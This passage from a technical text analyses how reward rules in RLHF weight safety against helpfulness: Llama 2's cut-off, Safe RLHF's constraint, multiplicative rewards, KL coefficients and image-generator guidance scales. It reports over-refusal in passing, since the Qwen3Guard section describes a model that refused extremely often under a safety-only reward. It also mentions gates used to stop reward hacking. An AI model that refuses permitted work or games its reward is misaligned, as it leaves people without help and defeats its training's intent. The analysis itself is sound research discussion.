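The case for dividing each reward by its spread on each prompt is weaker when the reward's units mean something. If a developer has decided that one unsafe answer is as bad as ten unhelpful ones, this division will override that decision. Dividing each reward by a fixed number, such as its standard deviation among the starting model's responses to a published set of prompts, puts the rewards on comparable scales while keeping the trade-off between them the same from prompt to prompt. Their influence will still drift as the policy changes, but the developer can measure that drift against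 a known starting point.

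## Cut-offs, gates and constraints in the reward

Some developers want to rule out certain trade-offs entirely. For instance, they don't want a response to make up for dangerous instructions by being very clear. So they add a rule with a threshold, such as a cut-off below which only safety counts, a gate that withholds all other rewards, or a limit on average harm. The position of the threshold still weights safety against other qualities, but this weighting is harder to see than a stated one.

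### Llama 2's safety cut-off

The best-documented example is still the one Meta published in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models. Its helpfulness and safety reward models each gave a response a score between 0 and 1, and Meta combined the scores like this:

- reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score is below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, in all other cases

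Meta then stretched and standardized the rewards, which doesn't change their order. The table applies the rule to two responses Meta published on which its reward models disagreed.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how organizers set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refuses to help sell customers cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

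The tag alone determines which of these earns a high reward. On untagged prompts, the reward is the safety score if that score is below the cut-off of 0.15, and the helpfulness score if it is above. The Ponzi explanation would have earned 0.149 with a safety score of 0.149, but 0.98 with a safety score of 0.151. A response that scores 0.16 for safety earns as much as an equally helpful one that scores 0.99, while being more helpful does not raise the reward of a response below the cut-off.

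The rule can also reward a very unhelpful response more for falling just below the safety threshold than for passing it. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns 0.05 if its safety score is above the threshold, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Meta could have avoided this by giving every response below the threshold a lower reward than any response above it.

Meta reported that, on its safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged at this cut-off were unsafe (precision) and 55% of all unsafe responses were flagged (recall). For every 100 unsafe responses, the filter missed 45 and wrongly flagged about 7 safe ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, the safety model caught 90% of unsafe responses, so Meta accepted many more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

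### The cost ratio behind a cut-off

Suppose the safety score were the true probability p that a response is safe. Let F be the cost of a false alarm (flagging a safe response) and M the cost of a miss (letting an unsafe one through). Flagging costs p × F on average, and not flagging costs (1 − p) × M. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p < M / (F + M)

A developer who sets the cut-off at t acts as if t = M / (F + M), which gives

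F / M = (1 − t) / t

For t = 0.15, the ratio is 0.85/0.15, so a false alarm counts as about 5.7 times as bad as a miss, which is a surprising priority for a safety rule. A cut-off of 0.5 would weight the two errors equally, and one of 0.85 would make a miss about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

This reading holds only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 15% of the responses scoring 0.15 are safe. Meta trained the safety model mainly to rank pairs, with an extra term for telling safe responses from unsafe ones, which doesn't guarantee calibration. The reported precision is at least compatible with calibration, since 11% of the flagged responses were safe and calibrated scores below 0.15 would put that share under 15%.

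But the test set consists of risky prompts, and the cut-off matters only on untagged prompts, because the safety score applies to tagged ones anyway. Unsafe responses are presumably much rarer on untagged prompts. Meta's figures imply that about 44% of the responses in its safety preference data were unsafe. The next table uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a response scoring 0.15 is safe. It assumes that the score is calibrated at that 44% rate, and that safe responses have the same distribution of scores on all prompts, as do unsafe responses.

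| Share of responses that are unsafe | Chance that a response scoring 0.15 is safe | What the cut-off implies |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 15% | A false alarm is 5.7 times as bad as a miss |
| 12% | 50% | Both errors are equally bad |
| 1% | 93% | A miss is 14 times as bad as a false alarm |

The same cut-off can therefore reflect opposite priorities, and nobody can tell which from the value 0.15 alone. To find out, an auditor would have to collect responses that score close to 0.15 on untagged prompts and have people judge how many are safe.

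### Whether setting a threshold takes a value judgement

Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this problem since the 1950s. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He pointed out that we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

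Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) used studies of the pollutant dioxin to extend the concept to earlier stages of research, including choosing methods and characterizing data. In a reward pipeline, annotators face the same kind of choice when they must label a borderline response as safe or unsafe.

The main reply came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. Their job is to assign probabilities, which other people can act on according to what is at stake for them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who states a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

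Philosophers still disagree, but their dispute matters less for rewards than for science. A cut-off in a reward is a decision about how to act, and Jeffrey agreed that such decisions depend on values. His view suggests a sensible division of labour, in which one team supplies calibrated probabilities of harm and another chooses the cut-off and records its reasons. Douglas's point would still apply to the labels used to estimate those probabilities.

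The division also depends on judges expressing real uncertainty. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines rewards in which a language model gives the probability that a response meets each criterion. Confident judgements end up close to 0 or 1, so the method behaves almost as if it used yes-or-no verdicts. Part of the threshold is then built into the judge rather than set by the developer.

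### Constraints and the price they imply

A developer can also limit the average harm of a model's responses instead of judging each response against a cut-off. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fitted a reward model R to the first set of comparisons and a cost model C to the second, which they also trained on safety labels. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The policy then has to solve this problem:

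maximize average R, subject to average C ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

average R − λ × (average C − d)

For a given λ, the policy maximizes R − λC, because λd is a constant. This is an ordinary weighted sum in which one unit of harm offsets λ units of helpfulness. The algorithm adjusts λ as training proceeds:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (average C − d)

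If λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and average harm is 2 units above the limit, λ rises by about 8%. It keeps rising while average harm is above the limit and falls once harm drops below it.

When training converges with the limit binding, λ equals the helpfulness gained per unit of extra permitted harm, for a small change in the limit. If extra harm added more helpfulness than that, a policy maximizing R − λC would cause more harm, and if it added less, the policy would cause less. Choosing d therefore sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. Suppose the best average helpfulness a policy can reach under a limit d is 10 − (4 − d)²/8, for d up to 4. The multiplier λ is then the slope of this curve, (4 − d)/4.

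| Limit on average harm (d) | Best helpfulness | Implied price of a unit of harm (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 3.9 | 1.75 |

A developer who sets a weight fixes the penalty per unit of harm but not the amount of harm, much like a government that taxes carbon. Setting a limit is more like capping carbon emissions. The developer fixes the amount of harm allowed, d, and training adjusts the penalty, λ, to meet it. The penalty can therefore change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, adding harder prompts to the training set will usually raise λ even if d stays the same.

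Dai and colleagues set the limit (−d in their notation) at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. They list these values alongside learning rates and batch sizes. Because the cost model also learned from safety labels, the logistic function roughly converts its scores into probabilities of harm. A cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance and a cost of −3 to about 5%. A limit of 0 on the average is therefore lenient, and moving it to −3 was a substantial change of policy.

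The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, for three rounds. Annotators judged 53.08% of its responses harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards. Its Elo ratings, computed from human head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Some of the improvement probably came from new data, since the team collected new preferences in every round and added prompts that had made the previous model fail.

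Safe RLHF also compared one round of its method with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on harm. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier λ, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should have the same optimum. The multiplier's advantage may come from the path training takes, or the best fixed weight may lie between those tested. The comparison is not evidence that a limit avoids a trade-off between helpfulness and harm.

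### Safe responses that make up for unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that every response had to be harmless. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. The change lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, so the pair satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

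Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The table compares it with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost model: harmless | GPT-4: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
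| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below 0, but 23% of its responses still had a cost above 0. RePO also slightly raised helpfulness in both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The Alpaca comparison is less controlled, because Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that others had trained and released.

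RePO still trades helpfulness against harm. Its multiplier can only rise, up to a maximum that the developer has to set. Until the policy is harmless on every prompt, that maximum limits how much helpfulness a unit of harm can offset.

Later methods tighten the constraint in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee with high probability that average harm is below the limit, so the developer also has to choose a confidence level. Because the constraint still applies to an average, safe responses can offset unsafe ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text and leaves the trained model unchanged.

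*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several "soft" and several "hard" objectives. Its training objective adds up the soft rewards, each multiplied by a chosen weight, and the hard rewards, each multiplied by λ. At any point in training, the exchange rate between a hard value and a soft one is λ divided by the soft weight.

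### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different rule for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. On safety-related prompts, one reward model scores how well the response follows the content policy and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but useless refusal also gets almost no reward, so the model has to offer something useful. The helpfulness score counts safe alternatives and well-explained refusals as help.

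The paper describes the aim as maximizing helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but the formula is less strict for borderline violations. A response with a safety score of 0.8 earns more than a fully safe one if it is over 25% more helpful. At 0.5, it has to be more than twice as helpful. The product therefore acts as a gate only at a score of 0 and trades safety against helpfulness at every other score. Which violations count as borderline depends on the safety reward model, so its scale largely determines how much extra helpfulness is needed to offset a violation.

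Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their approach to safety training. On roughly 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the model trained with the new approach gave safer responses when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe ones otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe responses were also more helpful, by over a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the new approach changed the earlier supervised training as well as the reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

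Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with a safety classifier's judgment as the only reward. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. Training the model instead with a hybrid reward that also penalized refusals and scored quality raised its safety rating from about 60 to over 97 out of 100 and slightly improved quality. On the prompts tested, most of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness arose because the safety-only reward did not distinguish careful answers from refusals.

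Rules that assign points to each outcome can also contain prices that their designers probably didn't intend. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), a model has to commit to a plan that identifies the threat in a prompt before it answers. The base reward is as follows:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a safe answer with a wrong plan is meant to stop the model from refusing everything. But once the plan is wrong, an unsafe answer scores half a point more than a safe one. A malformed plan also beats a correct one if the model has less than a 50% chance of following it with a safe answer. (The full reward adds other terms, which may offset these incentives.)

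### Sums, gates and strict priorities

A rule is compensatory if a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, give a formula for the exchange rate under any smooth rule I. To make up for losing one unit of x_j, one needs approximately this many units of x_r:

S_jr = (∂I/∂x_j) / (∂I/∂x_r)

In a weighted sum, the trade-off rate between two terms is the ratio of their stated weights, so a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in the other. Munda and Nardo object that, in a sustainability index, clean air could then compensate for a loss of drinking water.

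The next table applies four rules to invented responses to one risky but untagged prompt. "Strict priority" ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight sum | Llama 2 rule | Product | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4th |
| Borderline detail | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | **0.90** | 0.54 | 3rd |
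| General overview | 0.60 | 0.95 | **0.78** | 0.60 | **0.57** | 2nd |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **1st** |

The overview ranks first under both the sum and the product, the borderline answer under the Llama 2 rule, and the refusal under strict priority. Ranking by the product gives the same order as ranking by the geometric mean, which the Human Development Index has used to combine its components since 2010.

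A sum makes the trade-off between objectives visible and keeps it the same everywhere, and it rewards even a weak response for improving. Many trade-offs between helpfulness and caution are also reasonable, such as accepting a slight risk of misuse to give clear first-aid advice. But whoever sets the weights must consider how much of one objective should make up for a loss in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. That is a reason to consider safety more important, but it doesn't explain why two units of helpfulness should make up for one of safety.

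The moral case for gates is that some values should not be traded against each other. Most people would deny that a clear enough explanation could make up for helping someone build a bomb, and a developer who agrees cannot express that view with any weight in a sum. For the practical case, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when every criterion earns a fixed share of the reward, a policy can meet the easy ones and neglect the one that matters. It proposes grouping related criteria and rewarding a group only if the response meets all of them. GDPO's conditional length reward, described earlier, works similarly.

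The main objection to gates is that judges make mistakes. A developer who refuses to trade safety for helpfulness still has to choose a cut-off, which determines how many safe answers the gate rejects for each unsafe one it catches. Combining several gates increases the number of good responses rejected. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response violates any one of a set of hard constraints. If there are five constraints and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses on each, independently, about 23% of good responses get zero reward.

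A gate can also stall training. *What Broke & Why* reports that paying secondary rewards only for correct answers stopped reward hacking, but warns that this works only if responses pass the gate reasonably often. When nearly every response fails, nearly every reward is zero, and the policy has little to learn from. The book recommends partial credit, prior supervised training or starting with easier tasks. Partial credit makes the gate less strict, so a developer may have to accept some trade-offs early in training to make any progress.

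Strict priority suits a developer who thinks that no gain in helpfulness justifies any loss of safety. But with continuous scores, a response that scores 0.951 for safety beats one that scores 0.950, even if the first is useless. In practice, developers therefore have to define a level that counts as safe enough, which turns the rule into a gate. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes another version, which trains for safety first and helpfulness afterwards. But if the second stage has no safety term, nothing in its reward prevents the policy from losing the safe behavior it learned in the first.

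Munda and Nardo recommend a different non-compensatory rule for builders who want weights to express importance. It compares two options on each value and picks the option that is better on values with the greater total weight, regardless of the margins. This isn't a safe substitute for a gate. If safety has a weight of 0.4 and accuracy and brevity have 0.3 each, a response that is slightly more accurate and slightly shorter beats one that is far safer, by 0.6 to 0.4. The rule keeps a huge gain in helpfulness from offsetting a loss of safety, but it also treats a huge loss of safety the same as a tiny one.

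## Penalty coefficients and guidance scales

After a developer chooses the reward, a separate number sets how strongly training pushes the model towards it. For language models this is usually the KL coefficient, and image generators have a similar number called the guidance scale. Both act as exponents, so they can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty.

### What the KL coefficient weighs

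Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀(y) for the starting model's probability, r(y) for the reward and β for the KL coefficient. Training then tries to maximize

average r(y) − β × KL

where KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. Treat each π(y) as a variable, require the probabilities to add up to 1, and set the derivative to zero:

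r(y) − β × [ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + constant = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) treat the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In this view, a β of 0.1 weights the same evidence ten times as heavily as a β of 1.

The penalty also splits into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, so the objective is the same as

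average r(y) + β × average ln π₀(y) + β × entropy of π

Entropy measures variety, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. β is therefore the stated weight of both variety and writing what the starting model would likely have written. Changing β can't raise one weight without raising the other.

The formula also gives an exchange rate between reward and starting probability. If the starting model writes one response a tenth as often as another, the rarer one needs β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, more reward to become equally likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call β a "knob" between high reward and high starting probability, and describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the final odds e^100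 to 1, or more than 10^43 to 1, in favor of the higher-reward response.

In the earlier example, 60 annotators prefer a short answer and 40 prefer one with a safety warning. The reward gap of ln(60/40) multiplies the short answer's starting odds by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the short answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

| β | Starting model writes both equally often | Starting model writes the warning nine times as often |
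|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If the starting model is equally likely to include a warning or omit it, a policy trained with a β of 1 includes one in 40% of responses, matching the share of annotators who wanted it. With a β of 0.1, fewer than 2% of responses include a warning. If the starting model favors warnings, they still become this rare, but at a lower β.

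### Units, rounds and training length

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out that only the ratio of β to the overall scale of the reward matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A team that switches from marks between 0 and 1 to marks between 0 and 10 without changing β cuts the relative weight of variety to a tenth. Filters can also change this ratio. In the earlier example, keeping only unanimous labels tripled the reward differences, which is equivalent to cutting β to a third.

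GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so changing the reward's units doesn't affect the balance between reward and penalty. However, the division also makes that balance vary from prompt to prompt. Relative to the raw reward, the penalty has a weight of β times the group's standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest on prompts where the responses hardly differ in reward.

Some developers also replace the reference model during training, which resets the penalty. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that m rounds, each trained to the optimum, give the same result as one round with the penalty coefficient β divided by m. DeepSeek replaced its reference model every 400 steps, so five rounds could have reduced its effective coefficient from 0.001 to 0.0002. The reduction may have been smaller, because 400 steps may not be enough to reach the optimum in each round.

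Training length also works like a coefficient. Suppose, as before, that each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηr) and then rescales the probabilities. After T updates without a penalty, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(ηT × r(y)), which is the KL formula with 1/(ηT) in place of β, so training twice as long is like halving β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly under idealized learning. Real training can move the model less or more than this formula predicts. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that learning from its own samples tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty. But *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, GRPO without a penalty eventually settles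 on a single answer.

### Picking the best of n

A developer can also leave the model as it is, generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This has no β, but n does the same job. Suppose a response scores higher than a share u of everything the model writes for that prompt. It wins if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Without ties, the chance that a given response comes out on top is therefore proportional to

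π₀(y) × u^(n−1)

This is the KL formula again, with ln u as the reward and n − 1 in place of 1/β. If two responses are equally common, one at the 90th percentile of reward and the other at the 60th, the odds favor the higher-reward response by 1.5 to 1 when n is 2, about 17 to 1 when n is 8, and about 438 to 1 when n is 16. Most people would probably see the move from 8 to 16 as a decision about computing costs.

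Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so doubling all of them changes nothing, though the units of each component still matter.

Best-of-n sampling gains reward efficiently for a given amount of drift from the starting model. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that its KL divergence from that model is at most ln n, and that under certain conditions it approaches the KL-constrained optimum. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual formula for this divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate it. If a model writes only two responses, equally often, always picking the better one gives a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, however large n is, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

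### Variety and values in trained models

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model settled on a single number, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. The formula predicts a smaller loss of variety, because with equal rewards the model should keep its starting odds at any β. The additional loss presumably comes from how training proceeds.

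Researchers disagree about why policies collapse onto a few correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β favours collapse when the model can't represent the ideal spread over all correct answers. A policy that almost always succeeds with a few answers then scores higher than one that stays closer to the starting model but fails more often. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead attribute collapse to the usual kind of KL penalty, which lets a policy drop some good answers, and propose other measures of distance. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the main alternative and concluded that the size of β and the scale of the rewards matter more than the choice of measure.

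Their remedy changes the rewards instead of β. Among responses above a chosen quality threshold, it gives extra reward to those the starting model rarely writes, just enough to make all responses above the threshold equally likely at the optimum. On creative questions, one version averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and a reward model not used in training scored its answers higher. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve.

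*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) varied β, the strength of the penalty, and found that a larger β preserved some diversity in outputs but lowered accuracy in training. It argues that this trade-off is worthwhile if the starting model is already capable, but that a weak model needs the freedom to change. Developers can easily miss a loss of diversity because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal it.

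Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence about values in *Value Drifts*. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They also built preference data in which the chosen response always supported a position and the rejected one opposed it, or the reverse. The table shows the change in the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took the stance on immigration that the data favoured.

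| Method | Trained towards support | Trained towards opposition | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.0000005 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | 0.0000005 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | 0.00001 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes in the model's stances under PPO to its KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.05. When they varied the coefficient, the stances moved less at larger values. But the DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high as the PPO runs, which could explain much of the gap between the two methods. For DPO, they report that a smaller β kept the model closer to its starting point. The standard derivation of DPO implies the opposite, so developers should measure what β does in their own pipeline.

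A strong penalty protects whatever values the starting model has, which may be accidental. Before preference training, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions on one of two public datasets. In WildChat, 72% of the examples on these topics were neutral, and most of the neutral examples sampled were refusals inherited from an older OpenAI model. In Alpaca, 67% took a supportive stance. Raising β gives more weight to the mix of stances learned from whichever dataset was used, although developers usually choose such datasets to teach general skills.

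### Guidance scales in image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. With classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

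Here w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the model simply follows the prompted prediction, and higher values push further in the same direction. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual interpretation, in which guidance tilts the distribution of images towards those that fit the prompt. In its simplest form,

probability of image x is proportional to p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

where p(x) is how common the image is without a prompt and p(prompt | x) is how well it fits. Suppose two equally common types of image fit a prompt with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. At a scale of 1, the first is 1.5 times as frequent. At 7.5, the default for the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ratio is 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1. At 4, the default for the newer FLUX.2, it is about 5 to 1.

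These ratios illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows that guidance doesn't produce the distribution in the formula, because applying the exponent to noisy images at each step is different from applying it to finished images and then adding noise. Two standard ways of running the steps also give different results. *What does guidance do?* (2024) finds that strong guidance in simple cases pushes images to the edges of what fits the prompt, though *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that when there are many classes, this happens to only some classes.

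Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, offer a different account. In their mathematical model, guidance exaggerates distinctive features and also draws images towards one prototype, the image the generator would make if it started from zero noise. They tested this on a FLUX model, using prompts that left a feature open, such as which way a subject faces, and that produced two versions about equally often at a scale of 1. As the scale rose, the prototype's version became more common, but the other still appeared even at high scales. The loss of variety therefore has a limit, which the exponent formula doesn't include. Guidance can also change the balance between features that the prompt doesn't mention, where the formula would predict no change.

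### Prompt fidelity and who appears in the pictures

Some guidance clearly helps. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a scale of 1.5 improved an older model's FID from 9.62 to 2.27. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Higher scales usually worsen FID again, even though people tend to prefer the individual images.

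Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the share of women among the faces for an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales. The researchers then compared low and high scales for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings for each.

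| Effect of a higher scale | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased the male majority in mostly male occupations | 75.0% of cases | 96.2% of cases |
| Increased the female majority in mostly female occupations | 70.8% of cases | 39.6% of cases |

Kim and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the unprompted prediction, which leans female in both models. Guidance pushes the output away from that prediction, and so towards men. When they adjusted the unprompted prediction for each occupation, the variation on FLUX.2 fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, while a standard measure of prompt fidelity barely changed (28.18 to 28.17). About half of the variation was therefore not needed to follow the prompt.

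*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compares whole systems and finds a similar pairing. Generators that use a large language model to process the prompt follow it more closely and also show more demographic skew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance scale.

A fairness result at one guidance scale may not hold at another. Kim and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had trained to show men and women equally often at a scale of 7.5. Its share of women still varied by an average of 19.3 points across scales between 2.5 and 12.5. Testing every scale takes a lot of computation, since each combination of prompt, scale and random starting noise requires a new image. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the results from a model of the generation process.

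### Which images raters compare

The guidance scale also affects rewards, because developers train image reward models on people's choices between generated images. To build the public dataset *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) made a web app that showed users two images for their own prompt and asked which they preferred. The app varied the guidance scale, and when both images came from the same version of Stable Diffusion XL, users usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to favour the look of strongly guided images. Their own reward model, PickScore, often picked more attractive images than an older scorer did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt.

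Users who see two images at a time can't tell whether a hundred images would all look alike or nearly all show men. Their choices therefore contain almost no information about the main drawbacks of high guidance.

A fixed scale would avoid rewarding guidance itself but would limit what raters see. In the example of two image types, a random pair contains one of each 48% of the time at a scale of 1 but only 9% of the time at 7.5, so the reward model gets few direct comparisons between them at the higher scale. Varying the scale, as Pick-a-Pic does, is better if the dataset records the scale for each image, because developers can then check how much of a preference comes from guidance. Descriptions of later datasets don't always cover guidance scales. *FestDPO* (2026) mentions diverse scales for the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs, but for HPSv2, another large preference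 dataset, it lists only the kinds of images.

### Exponents that users can set

The same mathematics can make weights visible. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with several models, each trained on a different reward. At each step, their method picks the next token with the highest value of

π₁^(w₁) × π₂^(w₂) × …

where the user chooses the exponents, which add up to 1. If every model is at its KL optimum with the same β, multiplying whole-response probabilities in this way gives π₀(y) × e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β), up to a constant. That is the policy one would get by training on the weighted sum of the rewards. The method applies the rule token by token, which only approximates this.

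With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the weighted sum did better for harmlessness and humour but requires a new training run for every set of weights. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to image generators.

Even these exponents may not show how much weight each reward gets. If the first model was trained with a β of 0.05 and the second with 0.1, equal exponents give the first reward twice the weight of the second. Differences in reward units can also make equal exponents weight the rewards unequally. Users also have to know which weights they want, and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the right weights are "often not known in practice".

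### Numbers chosen for stability

Engineers could reply that they set these numbers to keep training stable, not to express a view about values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the main reason. A reward model learns from responses like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable for responses that are too different, so a penalty keeps the policy in the range where the scores are reliable. Practice fits this explanation. For instance, Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and nothing suggests that it valued variety half as much in the larger ones.

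This is a good argument for having a penalty, but it rarely justifies one particular value. If training is stable at both 0.1 and 0.2, stability is no reason to prefer either. In the earlier example with a cautious starting model, the choice between them determines whether 13% or 54% of the answers carry a warning.

Sometimes only a narrow range of β works, so the developer has to correct the balance in the rewards instead, as GX-Chen and colleagues did for variety. A published β is hard to interpret without the spread of the rewards, the number of training steps and how often the reference model was replaced.

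## How index builders choose and defend their weights

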